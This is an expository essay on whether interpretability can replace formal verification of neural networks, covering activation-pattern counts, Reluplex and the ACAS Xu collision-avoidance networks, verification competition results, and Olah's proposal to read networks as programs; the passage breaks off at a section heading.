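# Interpretability of neural networks as an alternative to formal analysis of their state space

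## What a network's states are and how many there are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process. No programmer wrote its rules, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do with an input outside its training data. In formal analysis, researchers try to prove properties of the network that hold for every input in a stated set. Interpretability researchers instead look inside the network for parts whose role a person can state briefly, hoping that a few such statements will cover many inputs.

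Much of the case for interpretability depends on the claim that a network of any useful size has too many possible states for any computer to check them all, so understanding its parts would have to replace some of that checking. However, "state" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the counts for a single small network can differ by a factor of 10^80 depending on what one counts. A large count is also a weaker obstacle to formal analysis than it looks.

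### The parts of a network

The basic component of a neural network is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The number a unit produces is its activation, which varies with the network's input, while the weights and biases stay fixed after training.

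The simple function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off. When the on/off setting of every ReLU is fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it computes a single linear formula for all inputs that share that setting.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current ones are transformers. Each layer of a transformer first lets every position in the text take in information from other positions (the attention step), then runs an ordinary block of units at each position separately. The model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Attention multiplies activations by one another, and many transformers use smooth functions instead of the ReLU, so the on/off analysis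 below applies strictly only to ReLU networks.

### Three things called states

In the most literal sense, a network's state is a complete list of its activations. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) uses "state" for the list of numbers that a layer's units produce for a given input. The state space is the set of states that can occur. The review *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025) similarly defines the state space of software and hardware in general as every state a system can reach from its starting state by permitted steps.

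People also count possible inputs, which is easier. A network with fixed weights produces one list of activations per input, so it can't have more states than possible inputs.

The third candidate is the activation pattern, the record of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Many states share one pattern (infinitely many, if the inputs are real numbers). The network is linear across all of them, so a method can use ordinary linear algebra to handle every input that produces the same pattern together. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) uses "state space" in a sense close to this when it says that ReLUs cause exponential growth in the "state space" a proof program must explore, since each ReLU adds a choice between on and off.

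*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The network has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three ReLUs each. The first layer computes x, y and −y, replacing any negative value with zero. In the second layer, the first unit subtracts the first and third of these values from the second, and the other two units copy the second and third. The output is the second layer's first value minus its second plus its third. For x = 1 and y = 3, the first layer gives 1, 3, 0, the second gives 2, 3, 0, and the output is −1. The state is the list (1, 3, 0, 2, 3, 0) and the activation pattern is 110110. Any other input with x above zero and y above x has a different state but the same pattern, and its output is also −x.

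Six ReLUs allow 2^6 = 64 conceivable patterns, but only seven occur. One reason is that y and −y cannot both be positive, so the second and third units in the first layer are never on together. Two of the seven patterns occur only on a half-line where y is exactly zero, and authors differ on whether to count them. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of a "linear region" in the literature, under which this network has three, four, five or seven regions. The differences matter for theorems but mostly not for the very large counts below.

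### Counting by brute force

Brute force means checking a claim by running the network on every possible input. A machine that completed 10^18 such checks a second would be much faster than the fastest supercomputers, which perform roughly that many single arithmetic operations a second, because one run of a network takes many operations. If that machine had been running since the universe began, about 13.8 billion years (4.4 × 10^17 seconds) ago, it would have made about 4 × 10^35 checks by now.

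| Quantity | Arithmetic | Count | Ages of the universe needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceivable on/off patterns of 300 ReLUs | 2^300 | 2 × 10^90 | 5 × 10^54 |
| Grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, 256 shades | 256^784 | about 10^1888 | about 10^1852 |
| Texts of 1,000 tokens, vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000^1,000 | about 10^4699 | about 10^4663 |

None of these is large by current standards. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard beginners' dataset, are images of 28 by 28 pixels, and 1,000 tokens is a page or two of prose. The machine would run out of time at the 119th ReLU, the fifteenth pixel or the eighth token.

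Most of those images are static and most of those texts are gibberish, but leaving them out shrinks the problem less than one might expect. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^1000 sensible texts of that length, and someone trying to make a model misbehave can also type gibberish.

Each added pixel multiplies the count by 256, and each added token multiplies it by 50,000. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the term "curse of dimensionality" for this exponential growth of the search space with the number of independent variables. Sampling more coarsely doesn't help enough. A grid with 100 values for each of five inputs has 10^10 points, which the imaginary machine would finish in ten nanoseconds, but a grid that allows each of 784 pixels to be only black or white still has 2^784 points, about 10^236.

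### Why most patterns never occur

The figure of 2^300 includes every combination of 300 ReLUs being on or off, whether or not any input produces it. The number of possible inputs limits how many of these combinations can occur. For example, *Reluplex* (2017) describes a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. If a computer stores each of the five inputs as a 32-bit number, there are 2^160 possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10^48. Each produces only one combination, so at most 2^160 combinations can occur, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^90 in the full count.

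Geometry brings the ceiling down much further. Take a single layer of ReLUs on two inputs. For each unit, a straight line across the plane separates the inputs that turn it on from the inputs that leave it off. One line cuts the plane into two pieces and a second line cuts it into four. A third line cannot pass through all four pieces. It crosses three at most, so three units give seven patterns and never eight. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take the general rule from a 1975 result by Thomas Zaslavsky. One layer of N ReLUs on d inputs has at most

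C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d)

patterns, where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of N. For N = 3 and d = 2 the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as with the lines. For 300 units on five inputs the last term, C(300,5), is 19,582,837,560 and the whole sum comes to 19,918,128,986, about 2 × 10^10. The imaginary machine could list them all in a fraction of a microsecond, and an ordinary computer could manage it too.

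So the naive count was too high by eighty orders of magnitude, but the correction depends on d being small. When d is at least N, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^N. A single layer of 300 units that reads a 784-pixel image can therefore have 2^300 patterns.

Depth also affects the number of regions. The boundary of a unit in a later layer is straight only within a region formed by the earlier layers, and it can bend wherever it crosses one of their boundaries. A bent boundary can cut through many more regions than a straight one. Serra and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of regions. For the ACAS Xu shape, six layers of 50 ReLUs on five inputs, it works out to 2,369,936^6, or about 1.8 × 10^38. They also prove that suitable weights can produce about 2.6 × 10^32 regions in a network of this shape, so the true maximum lies between the two. The imaginary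 machine would take about 400 times the age of the universe to work through the upper figure.

These are maxima over all possible weights, and nobody chooses weights to maximise regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked what is typical. They looked at networks at initialisation, meaning with the random weights from which training starts, and proved a bound on the average number of activation regions per unit volume of input space:

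(T × number of neurons)^d / d!

Here d is again the number of inputs, and T is a constant that depends on how steeply the units respond to changes in the input and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth affects the expression only through T, which stays bounded in networks whose layers are wide relative to the number of layers. For the whole input space, rather than a unit of volume, the paper gives a heuristic argument, not a proof, that the average number of patterns is at most the same expression without T. For 300 neurons and five inputs, that is 300^5 / 120, or about 2 × 10^10. On this account, a typical deep network has roughly as many patterns as a single layer with the same number of units.

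A unit adds many regions only if its total repeatedly crosses the on/off threshold as the input changes. For this to happen, either the total must swing over a wide range or the threshold must sit exactly where many small swings overlap, and random weights seldom produce either condition.

Training could in principle create many more regions, so Hanin and Rolnick tried to make it do so. They used networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 ReLUs. For these networks, their formula gives 96^2 / 2 = 4,608 regions, and the upper bound from Serra and colleagues is about 148 million. They trained the networks for 2,000 passes over the data to memorise random labels on random points, a task that needs a very jagged function and so would benefit from extra regions. The number of regions rose, but never by more than a small constant factor. The results were similar for networks trained on MNIST.

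I put moderate weight on this. The networks were small, and the MNIST counts come from lines and flat planes through the 784-dimensional input space, because counting gets slow in higher dimensions. The paper also notes that the constants behind T are not guaranteed to stay bounded during training. But there is some evidence from networks trained for a practical task. Antal and colleagues ran an exact analysis of ACAS Xu networks over one bounded region of the input space, splitting the inputs in two at every ReLU that could be either active or inactive. For each network with a reported count, this produced between 114,155 and 679,523 pieces. That is far below 10^38, though the analysis of some networks was still unfinished after 48 hours.

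The saving disappears as the number of inputs grows, because the number of inputs is the exponent in these formulas. With five inputs, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the typical count by about 32. For a network of 10,000 neurons that reads a 784-pixel image, the same expression gives about 10^1205. When a network has no more neurons than inputs, even the average-case bound of Hanin and Rolnick is again 2^N. Networks that read images or text have many inputs, so the networks with manageable counts are mostly those that read a few sensor values.

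For most networks, nobody knows the exact number of regions. Serra and colleagues obtained exact counts for trained digit classifiers with 22 ReLUs in two hidden layers, using an optimisation program on a machine with 40 processors. Stargalla and colleagues show why larger networks are difficult. Exact counting is #P-hard even with a single hidden layer, so no method can do it in time polynomial in the size of the network unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, it is hard even to decide whether a network has more than one region.

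### Large counts that gave way

Hardware engineers faced similarly large numbers of states decades ago. Model checking is a family of automatic methods for establishing that a system, such as a circuit, satisfies a precise requirement in every state it can reach. Early model checkers kept an explicit list of states. A circuit with n one-bit memory cells can have 2^n states, so the list became too long for any computer even when the circuit was too small to be of much interest. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) calls this the state explosion problem and puts the limit of the explicit methods of the time at about 10^8 reachable states.

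They got round this by storing a description of the whole set of states instead of listing them. They used a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests one yes/no variable at a time and merges any branches that continue identically. For the condition "a and b, or c and d", a table has 16 rows, but the diagram needs only four tests. It tests a, then b if a is true, and goes on to c and d if either a or b is false. With fifty such pairs, the table has 2^100 rows and the diagram has 100 tests, provided that it tests the members of each pair one after the other. A bad ordering of the variables can make the diagram exponentially large too.

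The checker then works on diagrams throughout, without visiting any state individually. To find every reachable state, it starts with the diagram of the initial states, computes the diagram of the states reachable in one more step, merges the two, and repeats until nothing changes.

Burch and colleagues tried the method on a simple processor pipeline with four registers. With 12 bits per register, the circuit has about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states, which the imaginary machine described earlier would take close to 5,000 years to list. The diagram of the circuit's possible steps grew only in proportion to the number of bits. This is because, for addition and the logical operation "exclusive or", each bit position needs only a few signals from its neighbour, such as the carry, and that number is fixed. The diagram can therefore represent the positions one after another without keeping most of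 the information about earlier ones. A version with 8-bit registers needed 42,000 nodes and about 22 minutes on a workstation of the day.

The method would have failed if the circuit had also multiplied, because in multiplication the amount of information that has to pass between bit positions grows with their number, and the diagrams quickly become too large to manage. Burch and colleagues say explicitly that their approach does not improve the worst case. A finite check can still settle some properties of systems with infinite state spaces, and Clarke and Lerda survey later extensions to such systems in *Model Checking*.

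So the number of states alone does little to determine whether a system can be analyzed. Researchers could analyze the pipeline because its 10^29 states had a short description and someone had found a notation for it. Something similar happens on a smaller scale in neural network verification, where Kuper and colleagues describe a solver that splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, which avoids large parts of the search.

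Whether trained networks have short descriptions is much less clear. An ordinary layer seems to resemble the multiplier more than the adder, since every unit can draw on every unit of the layer before and nothing in training favors keeping the information passing between them small. Any regularity that would allow a short description is probably not visible in the wiring diagram. Interpretability researchers are betting that it exists in features, the properties of the input that a network represents in its activations.

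### All inputs and tested inputs

Formal verification of a network means proving a statement of the form "for every input in the set S, the output meets condition C". S and C together make up the specification. A single counterexample in S makes the statement false, however rare it is.

Testing instead shows that C held for the inputs somebody tried. Suppose a tester draws a million images at random from all the small grey images in the table and finds no failure. The tester can then conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about three images in a million fail. Since there are 10^1888 images, more than 10^1882 of them could still fail. The conclusion also depends on how the tester drew the sample, so it does not carry over to real photographs or to images that an attacker has picked.

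Clarke, McMillan and colleagues make this point about hardware in *Symbolic Model Checking*, a separate paper with the same short title. Simulating every behaviour is impractical, and simulating only some can miss important events, especially when there are many states. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) demonstrates the problem for neural networks. The usual way to see what an ACAS Xu network recommends is to try a finite set of encounters between two aircraft and plot the advice. The paper's method instead computes the exact output at every point along a straight line through the input space. This is possible because the line crosses only finitely many regions, and the network is linear within each. The exact results included potentially dangerous behaviour, such as strong turn advice in places where the network otherwise advises a weak turn, and it is unclear how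 densely one would have to sample to be sure of catching every such case. The result covers every input on that line, but the input space has five dimensions, and encounters just off the line remain unchecked.

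## ACAS Xu: collision-avoidance networks small enough to verify

The ACAS Xu networks have become the standard test case for formal verification of neural networks. Each has only five inputs, a wrong output could contribute to a mid-air collision, and engineers can write much of what the networks should do as inequalities.

The designers of ACAS Xu first computed a lookup table of the best manoeuvre for each situation. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for the certified hardware that aircraft carry, so they trained neural networks to imitate it. The networks need less than 3 megabytes in total.

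### What the networks compute

The five inputs describe an encounter with one other aircraft, the intruder. They are the distance to the intruder (ρ), its direction (θ), its heading relative to the aircraft's own (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the last advice it gave (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds).

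Each network produces five scores, one for each possible piece of advice. The advice is either "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary) or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and four Stanford colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks ought to have. One of them says that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As inequalities, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the situation is

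1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
ψ ≥ 3.10
own speed ≥ 980
intruder's speed ≥ 960

and the requirement is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest of the five scores. At these speeds the two aircraft cover the distance between them in less than a second, so the property concerns a small and extreme corner of the input space.

To prove the property, a program searches for a violation, which is an input that satisfies all five inequalities and for which the "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any of the other four. If the program shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the region. Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot give that assurance.

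### How Reluplex searches

Everything in that search is linear except the ReLUs. The simplex method, an old and efficient algorithm for purely linear problems, looks for values that satisfy a set of equations and keep every variable within its bounds. It starts from a guess that satisfies the equations but may break some bounds. Then it repairs one broken bound at a time, adjusting other variables so that the equations still hold. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can move within its own bounds to bring it closer to its allowed range, the problem has no solution.

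One could apply this to a network by fixing each ReLU as on or off and solving a separate linear problem for every combination, but 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations. Reluplex postpones the choice. It represents each ReLU's input and output as two variables and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It then repairs the mismatch in the same way as a broken bound. It splits the problem into two cases, with the ReLU on or off, only after repairing the same ReLU five times.

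The paper illustrates this with a network of two ReLUs. The first unit receives the network's input x, the second receives −x, and the output y is the sum of the two units' outputs, so y is the absolute value of x. Suppose x must lie between 0 and 1, and the question is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero. Since y is too low, it raises y to 0.5, and it raises the first unit's output to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. But a ReLU with an input of 0 must output 0, so Reluplex raises that unit's input to 0.5 as well. That input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, and its output stays at 0. All the constraints now hold, so y can lie in that range, with x = 0.5 as an example. Reluplex finds this solution without having to consider the active and inactive cases of either ReLU separately.

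Reluplex also tracks the range of values each variable can take. If a ReLU's input can only be positive, the ReLU must be on, so Reluplex no longer has to consider the case where it is off. Katz's team often found that once Reluplex had split about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, these ranges determined whether each of the others was on or off.

The team first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two of the solvers solved none, two solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Gurobi was quick when it could avoid splitting a problem into cases, but otherwise ran out of time. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one.

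The ten properties were much harder. These are some of the results, with the times added up over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
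| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a real defect, a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations. The team planned to retrain the network.

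All these networks have the same number of units, but the program answered some questions in minutes and failed on another. The size of the input region explains part of the difference. The strong-turn property covers every angle, every speed and every distance up to 60,760 feet. The head-on property covers a region with about one 40-millionth of that volume.

Tests of local robustness show the same effect. A network is locally robust at an input, for a distance δ, if it gives the same advice for every input that differs from that one by at most δ in each coordinate. Katz's team tested five inputs on one ACAS Xu network. For one of them, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 but needed four hours with δ = 0.1. For another, it proved robustness at 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05. Each result covers only the neighbourhood of one input. The team also tried to prove a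 global version, in which any two nearby inputs anywhere must produce similar scores. This requires the solver to analyse two copies of the network at once, and the team managed it only for small networks.

### What NP-completeness implies

*Reluplex* includes a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because one run of the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample. It is NP-hard because a fast method for verifying every ReLU network could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly, and 3-SAT is a logic problem with no known fast general method.

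A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. To turn this into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. "Not x" is then 1 − x. A clause with the three terms p, q and r becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r))

which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The max is a ReLU. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and the verifier has to say whether the total can equal the number of clauses. It can do so exactly when the logic problem has a solution.

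The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, and the construction has to exclude these. The formula printed in the paper fails to do so, because it allows every value, including 0.5. The theorem still holds if one instead requires x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero, since for x between 0 and 1 this happens only at 0 and 1.

So no algorithm can settle every question of this kind in time polynomial in the size of the network, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The theorem is about the worst case over all networks and properties, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard. Even networks built from logic problems can be manageable. In the field's 2025 annual competition, three programs solved all 100 networks made from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. A trained network is not necessarily easy, either. Reluplex proved one property for 41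 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks but ran out of time on the other four, although all 45 have the same layout.

### Bounds first, then cases

Most of the best current verifiers start by calculating a range for each unit, then split into cases if the ranges are too wide. For example, suppose the input x to the two-unit network from earlier can now lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

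The simplest method passes intervals through the network. The first unit's total, x, lies between −1 and 1, so its value lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, whose total is −x. The output is the sum of the two values, so it lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this bound neither proves the property nor reveals a counterexample. The bound is too loose because the calculation allows both units to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

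Now split the first ReLU into its two cases.

- If it is on, x lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's total is then zero or negative, so its value is 0, and y is at most 1.
- If it is off, x lies between −1 and 0. The first unit's value is 0 and the second's is at most 1, so y is again at most 1.

Both cases satisfy the property, so it holds for every x in the range. Verifiers do this on a large scale with a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate bounds for the whole region, and if the bounds don't prove the property, they split the region in two and try again on each part. They discard the parts that pass and keep splitting the others until no parts remain, a counterexample appears or time runs out. They can split by the state of a ReLU or by the range of an input. Splitting by input range suits networks with few inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu.

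Better bounds reduce the number of splits. In linear bound propagation, the verifier records each unit's limit as a formula in the input instead of a single number. For a total z between −1 and 1, a ReLU's value is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line between its values at the two ends. The first unit is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. The two formulas add up to 1, so this method proves the property without splitting. In a deep network, the slack left by each line accumulates from layer to layer, and splitting becomes necessary again.

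### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare their programs every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The seventh edition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as an objective comparison of scalability and speed, with the organisers running every program on standard hardware. The detailed results below are from the 2025 competition, reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

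The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks, 16 in a regular track and nine in an extended one. A benchmark is a set of related problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. To solve a problem, a program has to prove the property or find a counterexample within the limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the regular track and 606 of the 749 in the extended one. More than a third of the problems it solved in the regular track came from a single benchmark of very small text classifiers, in which it solved every problem.

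The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. The benchmark has 186 problems, based on the same ten properties, and allows 116 seconds for each problem. Three programs solved all of them, proving that the property holds in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. The original attempts at some of these problems took days or never finished.

For other networks, the number of parameters (weights and biases) is a poor guide to difficulty. The following figures are all for α,β-CROWN:

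| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks (a special ReLU design) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators joined to a network that judges distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
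| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG-16 problems, even though VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. These problems start from changes to a single pixel. When so little of the input can vary, most units barely move and many ReLUs can't change state, so the number of ReLUs hardly matters. The image generators also have up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary.

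In the questions about the vision transformers, each of the 3,072 colour values could change by up to 1/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice. These networks also contain attention, whose multiplications, exponentials and divisions are harder to bound than a ReLU. The networks were still small, with two or three layers, and classified about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers had also replaced one standard component with a version that is easier to verify.

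Whoever proposes a benchmark also chooses its problems, so the percentages in the table don't fairly rank the benchmarks by difficulty. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer benchmark and removed the problems that a simpler method could already prove and those for which a standard attack found a counterexample. The VGG-16 benchmark has only 18 problems. The comparison does show that verifiers can settle narrow questions about a network with 138 million parameters but fail on slightly broader questions about one with 70,000.

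A verdict of "proved" also depends on the verifier being correct. One benchmark has 50 problems, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but two other verifiers wrongly declared 12 and 18 of the properties proved. Kaulen and colleagues also report counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another because the machines rounded numbers differently. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers left a full guarantee of correctness for later work. The organisers of the competition hope eventually to require verifiers to support any claim that no counterexample exists with a proof that a separate program can check.

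### The dispute over large models

Language models are far outside this range. They have billions of parameters, every layer contains attention, and the interesting questions concern every text a user might type. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, has called proofs about the weights of such models intractable. The competition results support his claim for current methods but can't rule out a better one.

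Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raises a different objection that faster verifiers would not remove. A proof needs an exact specification. A proof about events in the world also needs a mathematical model of the world, and it is only as reliable as that model. For the dangers that worry people most, such as an AI system helping somebody cause an epidemic, the model would have to cover biology and human behaviour in more detail than any science can supply.

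Both difficulties already appear with ACAS Xu. One of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it tested. The researchers then judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification, not the networks. If experts can misstate what they want from a network with five inputs and five outputs, specifications for a general assistant are likely to contain many more mistakes.

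The proofs also concern only the networks' output scores, not the motion of the aircraft. Proving that following the advice prevents collisions would require a model of how the aircraft respond and what the intruder does. An earlier project had used the lookup-table version of the controller to look for collision-free regions, and Katz's team suggested combining that analysis with theirs.

For language, even the input region is hard to define. One of the small text classifiers in the 2025 competition has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts the user's sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, takes 30 of these numbers as input. The benchmark's designers produced rewordings of each sentence, converted them the same way, and drew the smallest box around all the resulting points. The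 verifier checks the classifier on every point in the box, but the proof does not cover the language model. Some points in the box may correspond to no sentence at all, and some rewordings that a person would recognise may fall outside it. Across this benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 647 of 1,080 boxes.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro defend formal proofs in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They propose that an AI system should write software together with a proof that the software meets its specification, and that computers should run only software that has such a proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a short program that people can inspect can check it mechanically, so nobody has to trust or understand the system that found it. This avoids Hatfield-Dodds's objection because the proof is about the software, not the network's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope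 to extract ordinary programs from trained networks and verify those.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general scheme. Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex, is a co-author. The scheme combines a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on the world, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate can concern the network itself, a plan or controller the network has produced, or software around the network that blocks unsafe actions. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm, so the model of the world can include uncertainty.

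This answers part of Dickson's objection. Engineers already rely on imperfect models with safety margins when they certify bridges and aircraft, and for a narrow task the model can be quite good. The 2025 competition included small examples of this scheme, such as a benchmark that combines a controller for a simulated drone with a model of how the drone moves. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 of its problems about whether the drone remains stable. But the combined network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, and the model of the drone's motion is also a small neural network, trained to approximate the usual equations. If that approximation is wrong somewhere, the real drone may fall despite the proof.

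The critics can reply that checking outputs works only where somebody can specify precisely what a correct output is. That is feasible for a sorting routine, a chip design or a flight controller, and it covers some valuable uses of AI. Nobody has such a specification for medical advice or a contract summary. Filters around a model have the same problem, because a filter that recognises harmful requests needs a definition of harm, and if the filter is a neural network, it needs verifying too.

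On present evidence, Hatfield-Dodds is right about the weights of large models, and the case for proofs is strongest where it doesn't depend on those weights. How far the guaranteed-safety proposals can go then depends mainly on how many important tasks people can specify. AI systems may help by drafting specifications and models of the world. But people would still have to judge whether a draft matches what they intend, and the 35 violations in ACAS Xu came from a property that fits in one sentence.

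## Olah's proposal to read a network as a program

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, describes an alternative to formal verification for dealing with a huge input space. He compares a trained network to a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions without the names and comments that made the source code readable. Reverse engineers can often work out what a program does from these instructions. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to do the same with a network.

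### The argument

Olah compares a network's parameters to a program's instructions, its architecture to the processor that runs them, and its activations to the computer's memory. He compares a neuron, or a particular combination of neurons, to a variable, which is a piece of memory that holds one thing, such as a price or a date.

The argument starts from the curse of dimensionality, which ordinary programs face too. Nobody could test a sorting program on every list of 1,000 numbers, but a programmer can learn what it does to all of them by reading its few lines of code. Code describes a program's behaviour without growing exponentially with the size of the input. A network's parameters are also a finite description of everything the network does. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, but a compiled operating system is also very large, and people have often managed to understand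 such programs.

A parameter determines how strongly one activation affects another, so a reader can't understand it without knowing what both activations stand for. Olah's example is the line "y = x + 5", which is uninformative to anyone who doesn't know what x and y are. The activations are themselves a long list of numbers, so the curse of dimensionality applies to them too. Programmers solve the same problem with memory by dividing it into variables that they can understand one at a time. Olah concludes that researchers must divide activations in a similar way, and that this is arguably the central task of the field. He expects it to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program, and he doesn't expect the resulting explanations to be short.

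Olah considers three alternatives. Researchers can study toy networks with few inputs, which they can understand fully, but this avoids the problem. They can explain what a network does near one input, roughly as saliency maps do by marking the parts of an image that most affect the output. Like the local robustness proofs for ACAS Xu, this leaves the rest of the input space unexplained. Or they can consider only realistic inputs, an approach Olah once favoured. But realistic photographs still vary in a great many independent ways, since almost any object could enter the picture from any side.

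### What counts as a feature

Researchers call the variables of a network its features, but have found the word hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which Olah co-wrote, considers three definitions. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. This makes "car or cat" as good a feature as "car", so the definition doesn't help us decide how to divide the activations. The second counts only properties that people can understand, which would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had discovered and chemists had not. The third counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues prefer this one, although they admit that it is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because it refers to a larger network that may not exist.

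Most work on features also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, one for each neuron. The activations for an input are the sum of these lists, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The best-known example comes from networks that turn words into lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Directions are also plausible because a layer mostly multiplies and adds, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if the previous layer stored it as a direction.

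The evidence depends heavily on which features researchers look for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. When researchers used only weighted sums of its activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, they were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When they instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The network had stored the board linearly, but in terms the researchers had not thought of at first.

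Even 99 per cent accuracy shows only that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and check that the output changes accordingly. Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims a linear representation to specify the model, layer, feature and data, and whether they mean that the information is present or that the network uses it.

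### How much a list of features would save

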